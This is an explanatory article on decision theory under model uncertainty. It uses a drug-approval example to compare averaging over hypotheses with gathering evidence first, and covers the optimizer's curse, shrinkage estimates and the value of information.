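# Deciding when you do not know which model is right: averaging over hypotheses or observing first

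## What are the two ways of deciding when you do not know which model is right?

Decision-making under model uncertainty means choosing an action without knowing which of several models of the world is true. Drug regulators face this problem, as do central banks, engineers who certify bridges, governments setting climate targets and companies deciding whether to release an AI system. There are two standard procedures. The first is to give each model a probability, work out how well every action would do under each model, and take the action that does best on average. Statisticians call this averaging step marginalising. The second is to look for evidence that distinguishes between the models before choosing an action.

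Both procedures belong to Bayesian decision theory, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. Pierre-Simon Laplace was the first to work out the approach systematically, according to *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024). Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s by treating a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something.

### The parts of the problem

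A hypothesis, or model, is a complete account of how the world works that gives a probability to each outcome of each action. Suppose a regulator must rule on a new drug and has two hypotheses, that the drug is safe and that it is harmful. The regulator thinks the drug is 90% likely to be safe. It can approve the drug fully, approve it for a small group of patients, or refuse it.

| | Drug is safe (0.9) | Drug is harmful (0.1) |
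| --- | --- | --- |
| Full approval | +10 | −200 |
| Limited approval | +6 | −20 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The entries are utilities, numbers for how good each result is. Their sizes matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example in which a walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and must decide about an umbrella. Score carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0 and walking dry and unburdened at 10, and taking it wins by 5 to 4. Rescore the same three outcomes as 4, 2 and 8, which keeps them in the same order, and leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4. So the −200 in the drug table is a substantive claim: measured against refusal, fully approving one harmful drug does as much damage as fully approving twenty safe ones does good. (Doubling every entry, or adding the same amount to all of them, would change no decision.)

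The 0.9 and 0.1 are the regulator's prior, the probabilities of the hypotheses before any test. They might come from past cases, if about one in ten comparable drugs had turned out harmful. Often there is no such record, and Bayesians disagree about what to do then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, and for most of them a coherent prior must at least obey the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean that it must spread probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one.

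### Chance and model uncertainty

A regulator who knew the drug was harmful would still not know which patients would fall ill. This is chance within a hypothesis, and the table already includes it, because −200 is an average over everything that might happen to patients if the drug is harmful. Model uncertainty is not knowing which of the two columns is true.

The distinction between model uncertainty and chance matters because observation can reduce only model uncertainty. Suppose one coin is fair, and another is bent so that it lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with nothing to indicate which. For a single bet the two are equivalent, because each has a 50% probability of landing heads. But after three heads in a row, the probability that the bent coin favours heads rises from 50% to 93%, while the fair coin's probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%.

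Different fields have different words for these kinds of uncertainty. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, distinguishes physical uncertainty, which exists within each model, from uncertainty across models. Machine-learning researchers call the first "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, use "risk" when the probabilities are known, "ambiguity" when it is unclear how much weight each model deserves, and "misspecification" when the models' own probabilities may be wrong.

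The boundary between chance and model uncertainty also depends on which models you consider. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. Bad reactions to a drug may look like chance until someone adds a particular gene to the model.

More data does not always help either, even when the uncertainty is entirely about the model. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple example. In effect, a hidden fair coin has already landed, and an investigator can take readings in two places. Readings in the first place are random whichever way the coin landed, so even a million of them leave the odds at 50:50. A single reading in the second place reveals the result. The same problem would arise with the drug if it harmed only elderly patients and the trial enrolled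 only young ones. An observation can help distinguish two hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to its possible results.

### Averaging over the hypotheses

To marginalise, the regulator computes this for each action:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) × U(a, h)

Here a is the action, h is a hypothesis, P(h) is its probability and U(a, h) is how good the action is if h is true. The sum over all hypotheses is the action's expected utility. For limited approval it is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 3.4, which is higher than for either alternative.

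Marinacci describes the calculation as having two stages, first evaluating each action under each model and then combining the evaluations using the prior. The first stage is trivial in a two-by-three table but makes up most of the calculation in other settings. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for climate policy, where a single model may be a probability distribution over future states of the climate and each policy has its own costs and damages in each state.

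The procedure needs no new evidence and always gives an answer. But limited approval will turn out to be worth either 6 or −20, so the average of 3.4 will never be its actual value.

### Observing first

Now suppose a laboratory test flags 80% of harmful drugs and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. These percentages are likelihoods, which are the probabilities of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. Holmstrom (2003), in the MIT lecture notes *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, defines an experiment by its likelihoods because nothing else about it matters for the decision.

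The easiest way to see what a result means is to picture 1,000 drugs like this one.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 drugs with a flag, 80 are harmful, so a flag raises the probability of harm from 10% to 47%. Of the 830 without one, 20 are harmful, and the probability falls to 2.4%. These new figures are posteriors, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the observation. Bayes' rule is the same division in general form, with y for the observation:

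P(h | y) = P(h) × P(y | h) / P(y)

The denominator, P(y), is the overall probability of the observation, which comes from adding up the numerator over all the hypotheses. Here it is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 for a flag. (Marginalising gets its name from sums of this kind, which statisticians used to write in the margins of their tables.)

The test catches four out of five harmful drugs, but a flagged drug is still slightly more likely to be safe than harmful, because safe drugs are so much more common that false alarms outnumber true ones. Rescorla gives a starker medical example, in which a disease affects 2.5% of people and a blood test is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the person has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only a 33% probability of having the disease. Concluding that the patient is probably ill would be an example of the base rate fallacy.

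The regulator can keep updating as new evidence arrives. If it ran a second test with the same error rates, and the errors were independent of those in the first, a second flag would raise the probability of harm from 47% to 88%. The posterior from one test serves as the prior for the next, and Holmstrom notes that updating in stages gives the same posterior as updating on all the results at once.

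The posteriors also average back to the prior, since 47% with probability 0.17 and 2.4% with probability 0.83 come to 10%. So a regulator cannot expect a test to make the drug look safer on average. The test may do so, but a flag, though less likely, would change the probability by more, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Unless the observation settles which model is right, the regulator must still average over the models after updating, using the posterior instead of the prior. After a flag, limited approval has an expected utility of about −6.2 and full approval does far worse, so the regulator should refuse. With no flag, limited approval has an expected utility of about 5.4 and remains the best action.

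### One plan that contains both

An ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and computing power, therefore has no need to pick one procedure over the other. Before the test, it can draw up a plan that assigns an action to each possible result, and judge the plan by averaging over the hypotheses and the results together:

EU(plan) = Σₕ Σᵧ P(h) × P(y | h) × U(plan(y), h)

The table below shows how much each action adds to this sum if the plan prescribes it after a given result. For example, limited approval after no flag adds 0.81 × 6 + 0.02 × (−20) = 4.46.

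| | After a flag | After no flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full approval | −15.1 | 4.1 |
| Limited approval | −1.06 | 4.46 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Three actions and two test results give nine possible plans. A plan's expected utility is the sum of one entry from each column, so we can find the best plan by picking the largest entry in each column, without comparing all nine. That plan is to refuse after a flag and give limited approval otherwise. Its expected utility is 4.46, compared with 3.4 for the best choice without the test.

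Dividing the "flag" column by 0.17, the probability of a flag, turns its entries into posterior averages without changing their order. Taking the largest entry in a column is therefore the same as waiting for the result and then choosing on the posterior. Holmstrom states the general result that planning in advance and choosing afterwards "give the same answer". Hansen and Sargent also derive the equivalence, on the condition that the actions available after one result do not depend on what the plan prescribes after another. A quota on the overall share of drugs approved would break this condition, because leniency after one result would require strictness after the other.

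An ideal reasoner uses the same method to decide whether to run the test at all. A lecture at Linköping University describes the problem as two decisions, first whether to acquire data and then how to act on whatever is known at that point. This is a better description than the natural one the lecture starts with, in which one either acts on current information or waits for data. The first decision weighs the possible benefit of the data against what it takes to get them.

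The same reasoning applies to choosing between experiments. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of that field, traces the formal treatment to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 scored each possible experiment by averaging over both the results it might give and the unknown quantity it is meant to measure. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds the underlying account of what evidence is worth already in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and treats the decision to inquire as a choice like any other. If gathering evidence uses up nothing of value, an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by gathering it before deciding.

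### Why they compete in practice

Gathering evidence usually requires giving something up, often time. Hansen and Sargent consider both how to weigh alternative models and whether to act now or wait to learn more. They write that waiting, though tempting, can do enough harm that some action now is prudent even for someone who expects to know more later. If the drug is safe, patients go without it during every month of testing.

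Some mistakes are also harder to repair than others. A regulator who refuses a safe drug can approve it next year, but withdrawing a harmful drug does not undo the injuries it has caused. The ideal plan accounts for this difference if the utilities include what each action leaves possible later. A regulator who scores only the immediate results will undervalue waiting.

The plan also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose the drug is safe by itself but deadly in combination with a common painkiller. If the regulator never thought of this possibility, it has no probability and the average leaves it out. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot add it later, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Ghirri and colleagues point out that when the list may be incomplete, even the meaning of the prior is in doubt, because 0.9 cannot be the probability that "safe" is the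 correct model if perhaps neither model is correct. They suggest reading it as the decision-maker's belief that this model is the best available approximation. Observation has one advantage over averaging here, because a cluster of deaths that neither hypothesis made likely would at least alert the regulator that something was missing.

The ideal plan also requires a lot of computation. Ten tests with yes-or-no results have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and the regulator needs an action for each. It must also decide which test to run first and when to stop. Real problems usually involve more than two hypotheses, and a reasoner that is part of the world it models cannot hold even one complete description of that world. People, institutions and machines therefore carry out parts of the ideal plan and skip the rest. Some settle on rough probabilities and act on the average, with little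 thought for what they could have learned first. Others keep gathering evidence without having worked out what they would do differently after each result. Refining probabilities and gathering evidence draw on the same limited attention, so the time the regulator's staff spend refining the 0.9 is not available for the test.

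## What does averaging over hypotheses achieve, and when does it mislead?

In the drug example, limited approval has the highest average, at 3.4, compared with 0 for refusal and −11 for full approval. But it is not the best action under either hypothesis, since full approval is better if the drug is safe (10 against 6) and refusal is better if it is harmful (0 against −20). A regulator that first decided whether the drug was safe, and then chose the best action for that conclusion, would never give limited approval, however good its evidence.

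To find a compromise of this kind, the regulator must keep both hypotheses in the calculation until it compares the actions. Over 1,000 drugs like this one, limited approval would gain 5,400 from the 900 safe drugs and lose 2,000 on the 100 harmful ones, a net gain of 3,400, while full approval would lose 11,000 overall. Averaging also comes with the modest guarantee that it never selects an action if another does better under every hypothesis, because the other action would have the higher average whatever the prior.

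### The cost of acting on the likelier hypothesis

Since the drug is 90% likely to be safe, a regulator might simply treat it as safe and approve it fully. On average this does 14.4 worse than limited approval. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of including uncertainty, or EVIU. Max Henrion introduced the measure, and *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (Morgan and Henrion, 2012) is the textbook chapter on it. In the notation of the last section,

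EVIU = EU(a\*) − EU(a₀)

where a\* is the action with the highest expected utility and a₀ is the action that would be best if a single guess about the world were certainly true. Both terms average over all the hypotheses, so for the drug the formula gives 3.4 − (−11) = 14.4.

When the unknown is a quantity, such as next year's demand for electricity, the single guess is usually its average value. *Power System Transition Planning* (2025) compares two plans for long-term investment in an electricity system. The first, based on the average value of each uncertain input, had an expected cost of $15.73 billion across the full range of scenarios. The second, optimised against all the scenarios together, had an expected cost of $13.56 billion. Engineers call the difference, here $2.17 billion, the value of the stochastic solution. The first plan cost more mainly because of higher running costs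 and the penalties for cutting off customers or discarding surplus power.

The EVIU is never negative, but it is often zero. If fully approving a harmful drug did 20 units of damage instead of 200, full approval would have the higher average value, 7 against 3.4, and a regulator that ignored the possibility of harm would make the same choice as one that considered it. With a 10% probability of harm, ignoring it leads to a worse choice only if the damage exceeds 56 units.

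### How much depends on the prior

The regulator may not trust its figure of 10%. Writing p for the probability of harm, the three averages are:

| Action | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Full approval | 10 − 210p |
| Limited approval | 6 − 26p |
| Refusal | 0 |

Full approval wins only if p is below 2.2%, and refusal wins only if p is above 23.1%. Two experts who put the probability of harm at 5% and 20% disagree by a factor of four and should still recommend the same action. It is therefore worth working out the thresholds before arguing about the prior, because often the only thing left to settle is which side of a threshold the prior is on. (After the laboratory test fails to flag the drug, p falls to 2.4%, just short of the point at which full approval would become the best choice. There a small disagreement does matter.)

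Underestimating the prior can lead to a larger loss than overestimating it. If the regulator uses a prior of 1% when the right figure is 10%, it approves the drug fully and does 14.4 worse than it could have. If it uses 10% when the right figure is 1%, it gives limited approval and does only about 2.2 worse.

### Averaging over the chance that your own argument is wrong

A probability may also come from a calculation with a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat this possibility as one more thing to average over. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

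P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report makes a seemingly solid argument that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument has one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a million to the overall probability of catastrophe. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so the report's calculation has almost no effect on the answer.

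Assuming that only one argument in a thousand fails is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. For a particular argument, they suggest separately estimating the probability that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. If each probability is 99%, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

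P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability would be about two in a billion, close to the report's figure. So the formula shows that the report alone cannot justify a figure of one in a billion, but it does not show what the right figure is.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the report had overstated the risk as that it had understated it. But when the stated probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw probably means that the risk was understated. They say a second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because it makes it less likely that every argument has failed.

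For moderate probabilities the correction is tiny, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. But it can decide a case when the threshold for action is low. Suppose a company's dossier implies that its drug has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which would justify full approval. The regulator believes that one dossier in ten has a serious flaw, and that 30% of the drugs with flawed dossiers are harmful. The probability of harm is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. That is above 2.2%, so the regulator should give only limited approval. (Models that nobody has thought of are part of "not A" here, and the formula gives no help in guessing what they predict.)

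### The optimizer's curse

The calculations so far took the utilities as given, but in practice they are estimates too. Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a bias even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of ten options that are all equally good. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the ten is too low only if all ten are, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

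To see how far off the winner will be, let F(x) be the probability that a single error is below x. The probability that all ten errors are below x is F(x)¹⁰. For x = 1.5s, F(x) is 0.933 and its tenth power is 0.5, so half the time the winning estimate is more than 1.5s too high. Its average error is

∫ x × 10 F(x)⁹ f(x) dx ≈ 1.54s

where f is the probability density of a single error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, goes through the derivation and reproduces the figures for smaller numbers of options. The average overestimate is 0.56s with two, 0.85s with three and 1.03s with four. It grows slowly after that, reaching about 2s with thirty options, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the subject.

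The bias does not depend on the options being equally good or on the errors being normal or independent. Ben-Haim's proof compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The chosen option's average error therefore cannot be negative.

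Real differences between the options make the bias smaller, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They took three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart and originally reported an average overestimate of 0.22s. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, traced this to a mistake in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54s. (The analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time in this case.)

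Shared errors also reduce the bias. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst chooses it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. An error in the regulator's prior is shared by every action whose value depends on the drug, but it does not affect them all equally. Underestimating the probability of harm by one percentage point adds 2.1 to the average for full approval and only 0.26 to the average for limited approval, so it favours the riskier action.

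The optimizer's curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what a choice will achieve, but the choice itself may still be good, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the error in the estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option, which they call regret. Suppose the chosen option has an estimated value of 12 and a true value of 7, while the best available option has a true value of 9. The estimate is 5 too high, but the regret is only 2. In their simulations of experiments with two treatments, no correction reduced regret more than picking the treatment with the higher raw average, though corrections often gave a better forecast of how well the winner would perform.

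That forecast matters when someone has to decide whether the winner justifies its cost. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used a model to design a policy and then reported how much it would improve outcomes. All but two evaluated the policy with the same kind of model they had used to design it, and 35 used exactly the same model. Bastani and colleagues then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, under conditions where no method could beat random assignment. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%.

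Published estimates of the gains from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The original method could have produced estimates that large even if there were no gains. The simulation does not show that the estimates are wrong, and one of the teams behind them has since obtained promising preliminary results with a method that avoids the problem.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of options of this type have mean m and standard deviation t. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the revised estimate is

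w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here V is the original estimate. The formula "shrinks" every estimate towards m, and it shrinks noisier estimates more strongly. For ten equally good options, t is zero, so w is also zero. All ten revised estimates then equal m, and the overestimate of 1.54s disappears if m is correct.

Choosing the highest revised estimate does not bring the bias back. A revised estimate is an option's average true value given the estimates the analyst has seen. The analyst ranks the options using those same estimates, so learning which option ranks highest adds no information.

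If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, shrinking them lowers expectations without changing the ranking, which fits what Berman and colleagues found about regret. If some are noisier than others, the ranking can change. Suppose a well-studied drug has an estimated value of 8 with an error of 2, and a little-studied one has a value of 12 with an error of 6. With m = 0 and t = 4, the revised estimates are 6.4 and 3.7, and the well-studied drug moves ahead.

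With t = 12, though, they are 7.8 and 9.6, and the little-studied drug stays ahead. The choice depends on whether t is above or below about 7.7. Ben-Haim objects to the whole approach because someone has to supply these distributions, and he asks where they should come from.

A company that runs thousands of experiments can use its past results to estimate the spread of true effects, as Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do for Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They also shrink extreme results less than the simple formula does, because that formula reduces the highest estimates most, including those for any options that really are exceptional. They show that the revised estimates need no further correction if a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but do need it if the company tests a single change many times and keeps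 only the favourable results. For one-off decisions there may be no comparable record, and the prior for t is then a judgement.

### Is maximising the average a poor strategy?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, draws a stronger conclusion from the optimizer's curse, that an agent unsure which hypothesis is true should not maximise the mean at all. In Dearnaley's example, action A is worth 1 for certain. Action B is worth 10,000,002 under a hypothesis that is about 99% likely, and −1,000,000,000 under another that is about 1% likely. Dearnaley puts B's mean at about 1.98. An agent that maximises the mean would choose B, accepting roughly a 1% chance of disaster for an expected gain of less than one unit over A. Dearnaley would take A and look for a safe way to learn more about B.

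The stated mean of 1.98 for B is correct only if the probability of disaster is 1/101, or about 0.990%. At exactly 1%, B's mean is −99,998 and an agent that maximises the mean chooses A. In one way this helps Dearnaley's case. Adding one in a billion to the probability of disaster brings B's mean below A's, and no real agent knows the probability of a hypothesis that precisely, so the mean of 1.98 is useless as a guide to whether B is worth choosing.

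But that is a reason to estimate the mean better. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. These average to 1%, so B's mean is again −99,998 and the agent turns B down. Or suppose the agent noticed B because it looked like the best of many similar gambles. Then the optimizer's curse suggests that 0.990% is too low. If correcting for this raises it to 1.1%, B's mean falls to about −1.1 million. In both cases the agent rejects B by maximising a mean that accounts for its uncertainty.

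A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objects that adjusting a set of estimates only produces another set of estimates with the same problem. This is wrong for an ideal reasoner, because an exact posterior mean stays correct after selection. But the objection is partly right for a reasoner that can only approximate the posterior, because each approximation has its own error and picking the highest estimate favours overestimates.

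Dearnaley instead proposes ranking actions by a lower confidence bound, a value that the agent is, say, 99% sure an action will reach, and making the bound stricter when there are more options. This takes less work than a full correction and, like shrinkage, penalises options the agent knows little about. But at the probability that gives B a mean of 1.98, B succeeds just over 99% of the time, so its 99% bound is 10,000,002 and the agent would choose it. With a stricter bound, the agent would reject B. However, a strict bound does not account for how large the benefits are. Even a 99% bound would make the regulator refuse the drug, and would still do so if the benefit of limited approval rose from 6 to 6 million.

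The strongest part of Dearnaley's argument is that comparing only A and B leaves out the option of investigating first. The risk in B comes from uncertainty about which model is right, and the agent may be able to reduce that uncertainty. Dearnaley accepts that if the risk were pure chance, with exactly known probabilities, the agent could only take the gamble or leave it.

The Bayesian reply is to count investigation as a third option, as the regulator can with its laboratory test. If a safe test would reveal which hypothesis is true, the agent could run it, then choose B if the test ruled out disaster and A if it did not. With the probability of disaster at 1/101, this plan has a mean of about 9.9 million before subtracting the cost of the test. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) gives the general rule that the value of learning something is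 the expected value of choosing after you know it, minus the expected value of the best choice you could make without it. By that rule the test is worth almost 9.9 million, and an agent that maximises the mean over all three options would run it before considering B if it cost less than that.

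## How much is an observation worth before you act?

By the same rule, the regulator's laboratory test is worth 1.06, the difference between 4.46 with the test and 3.4 without it. Decision analysts call this difference the value of information.

The 1,000 drugs show where the figure comes from. Without the test, the regulator gives all of them limited approval. With it, the regulator refuses the 170 that the test flags. Refusing the 80 harmful ones avoids a loss of 1,600, and refusing the 90 safe ones gives up 540, which leaves a net gain of 1,060. The test worsens the decision for more drugs than it improves, but it is still worth having because limited approval of a harmful drug loses 20 and refusing a safe one loses only 6.

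If a test never made mistakes, the regulator would fully approve every safe drug and refuse every harmful one, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Perfect information is therefore worth 9 − 3.4 = 5.6. No study of whether the drug is safe can be worth more than that, so the regulator can turn down any that costs more without examining its design.

The next table keeps the false alarms at 10% and varies the share of harmful drugs that the test catches.

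| Harmful drugs caught | Best action after a flag | Best action after no flag | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Limited approval | Limited approval | 0 |
| 80% | Refusal | Limited approval | 1.06 |
| 95% | Refusal | Full approval | 3.7 |

The 95% test is worth more than three times as much as the 80% test because a clean result from it justifies full approval. Only 5 of the 815 drugs it does not flag are harmful, or 0.6%, and full approval is the best action when that share is below 2.2%. A clean result starts to justify full approval at a catch rate of 82%. Just below that rate, each extra percentage point adds 0.02 to the value of the test, and above it each point adds 0.2.

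The 25% test provides evidence but has no value for this decision. A flag raises the probability of harm from 10% to 22% and a clean result lowers it to 8.5%, but limited approval is the best action at any probability between 2.2% and 23.1%. An observation has no value for a decision if the same action would be best after every possible result. A regulator can check for this before commissioning a study by writing down what it would do after each result.

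### When to pay for an observation

If a test costs c whatever happens, testing first has an expected utility of 4.46 − c and beats choosing now only if c is below 1.06. The cost may also depend on which hypothesis is true. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of testing the sharpness of a thorn with a finger. For the drug, suppose that waiting for a result costs 2 in lost benefits if the drug is safe and nothing if it is harmful. The expected cost is then 1.8, which is more than the value of the 80% test but less than that of the 95% test. Savage's general rule is to pick the observation with the highest value minus expected cost, counting observing nothing as an option.

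The candidates should include series of observations, because values do not simply add up. Two runs of the 80% test, with independent errors, are together worth 3.42, since two clean results justify full approval and one does not. If each run costs 1.5, a single run is not worth its price but the pair is. A regulator that judged each test separately would never start. (It would do better still to pay for the second run only if the first was clean.)

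### Why free evidence cannot lower expected utility

The value of information was zero or more in all these cases. A theorem guarantees this under certain assumptions: if an observation costs nothing, observing and then choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. To prove it, let

g(a, y) = Σₕ P(h) × P(y | h) × U(a, h)

This is what action a adds to a plan's expected utility if the plan prescribes it after result y.

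1. An agent that chooses now takes the same action whatever the result would have been. The probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each hypothesis, so summing g(a, y) over the results gives back EU(a). The value of choosing now is the largest of these sums, maxₐ Σᵧ g(a, y).
2. An agent that observes first can take a different action after each result. The value of observing is Σᵧ maxₐ g(a, y).
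3. Let a\* be the best action now. After any result y, the best action adds at least as much as a\* does, so maxₐ g(a, y) ≥ g(a\*, y). Adding up these inequalities over all the results gives the theorem.

The two values are equal only if a\* remains a best action after every possible result. With the 80% test, limited approval adds −1.06 after a flag, but a regulator that observes first can refuse instead, which adds 0. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by giving each state the tax system best for that state as by imposing one system on the whole country.

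The guarantee holds only in expectation, before the result is known. Pettigrew stresses that even true evidence can mislead, as when a false alarm leads the regulator to refuse a safe drug.

### Where the theorem came from

Philosophers usually call the result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds essentially the same argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper. Hosiasson considered a playing card lying face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But if its back is marked, and only a fifth of marked cards are face cards, the probability is 1/5. Each figure is correct for the information it uses, so we need a reason to prefer the second.

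Hosiasson answered that acting on more information gives a higher expected gain. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of red and blue coins. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%, with an average of 50% across the bag. Someone who bets 1 at even odds without seeing the coin's colour has an expected gain of zero. If they see the colour first, they can bet on heads for red and tails for blue, with expected gains of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

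Ramsey had already proved a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for decades. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, shows that the expected utility of the best action, plotted against the probability of a hypothesis, is a curve that bends upwards. For the drug, the graph falls steeply from 10 when harm is impossible, then more gently through 3.4 at a 10% probability of harm, and is flat at 0 beyond 23.1%. The 80% test moves the probability to either 2.4% or 47%. The expected utility after the test lies on the straight line between the graph's values at those two points, and at 10% that line is 1.06 above the graph.

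Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its action continuously, as a doctor can adjust a dose. The curve then bends everywhere, so any relevant evidence has some value. With only three actions, the graph consists of straight segments. Both results of the 25% test lie on the same segment, so that test has no value.

Savage's book, first published in 1954, left the formal result as an exercise but gave a one-line argument, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Good's note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived Hosiasson's puzzle in 1957. Good added that consulting evidence you already hold is itself an observation, so the theorem also explains why you should use all of it.

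### When observing changes the situation

Savage's one-line argument is that an agent cannot expect to lose by looking if it can always return to the choice it would have made without looking. The theorem can therefore fail when looking might remove that choice. Suppose the law requires the regulator to refuse any flagged drug, and a useless test flags 10% of drugs at random. Even if the test is free, it lowers the regulator's expected utility by 0.34, because one drug in ten loses a limited approval worth 3.4.

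*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's formal conditions. The state of the world must not depend on the agent's actions, the agent's preferences must stay consistent over time, and its beliefs must follow the rules of probability even over infinitely many hypotheses.

The proof also uses the same utilities before and after the observation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure that it is dry, having lit it a little while ago to check. Manufacturers face the same problem when they test fuses by blowing them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first read a summary that reveals the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader is better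 off choosing without it. (If the only way to learn about a drug is to give it to patients, the observation is itself a risky action.)

Other people may also react if they know you have looked. In a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler describes, two players do not know which of two equally likely states they are in. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 can get 2 from a safe option, or try one of two risky options that each yield 3 in one state and nothing in the other. Player 2 plays safe, so Player 1 cooperates and both get 2. Now suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this. Player 1 expects Player 2 to take the winning risky option, which would leave Player 1 with nothing, and so stops cooperating. Player 2 ends up with at most 1.5. Player 2 would have got 3 by learning the state in secret, so the loss comes from Player 1 knowing that Player 2 has learned it.

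*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) studies a seller who can give some free information to a buyer who cannot refuse it. The buyer's expected direct loss is at least as large as the seller's expected gain in revenue.

Schwarz also describes a case in which looking changes the agent's own behaviour but not the payoffs or anyone else's behaviour. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone offers you a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. If you don't read it, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to $0.90. After reading the note, you can no longer make the uninformed choice that the psychologist predicted.

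### When the agent misreads its evidence

The proof assumes that exactly one of the possible results is true in each case and that the agent learns which. Pettigrew shows that without this assumption, an observation can lead you to accept a losing bet. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre, and a bet wins 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. On average the bet loses a third of a unit, so you should decline it. Now suppose you can ask about the colour, and you will hear "rose or teal" if it is either of those and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If you only rule out the colour that the answer leaves out, teal now has a probability of one half and the bet seems to be worth +0.5, so you accept it whichever answer you hear.

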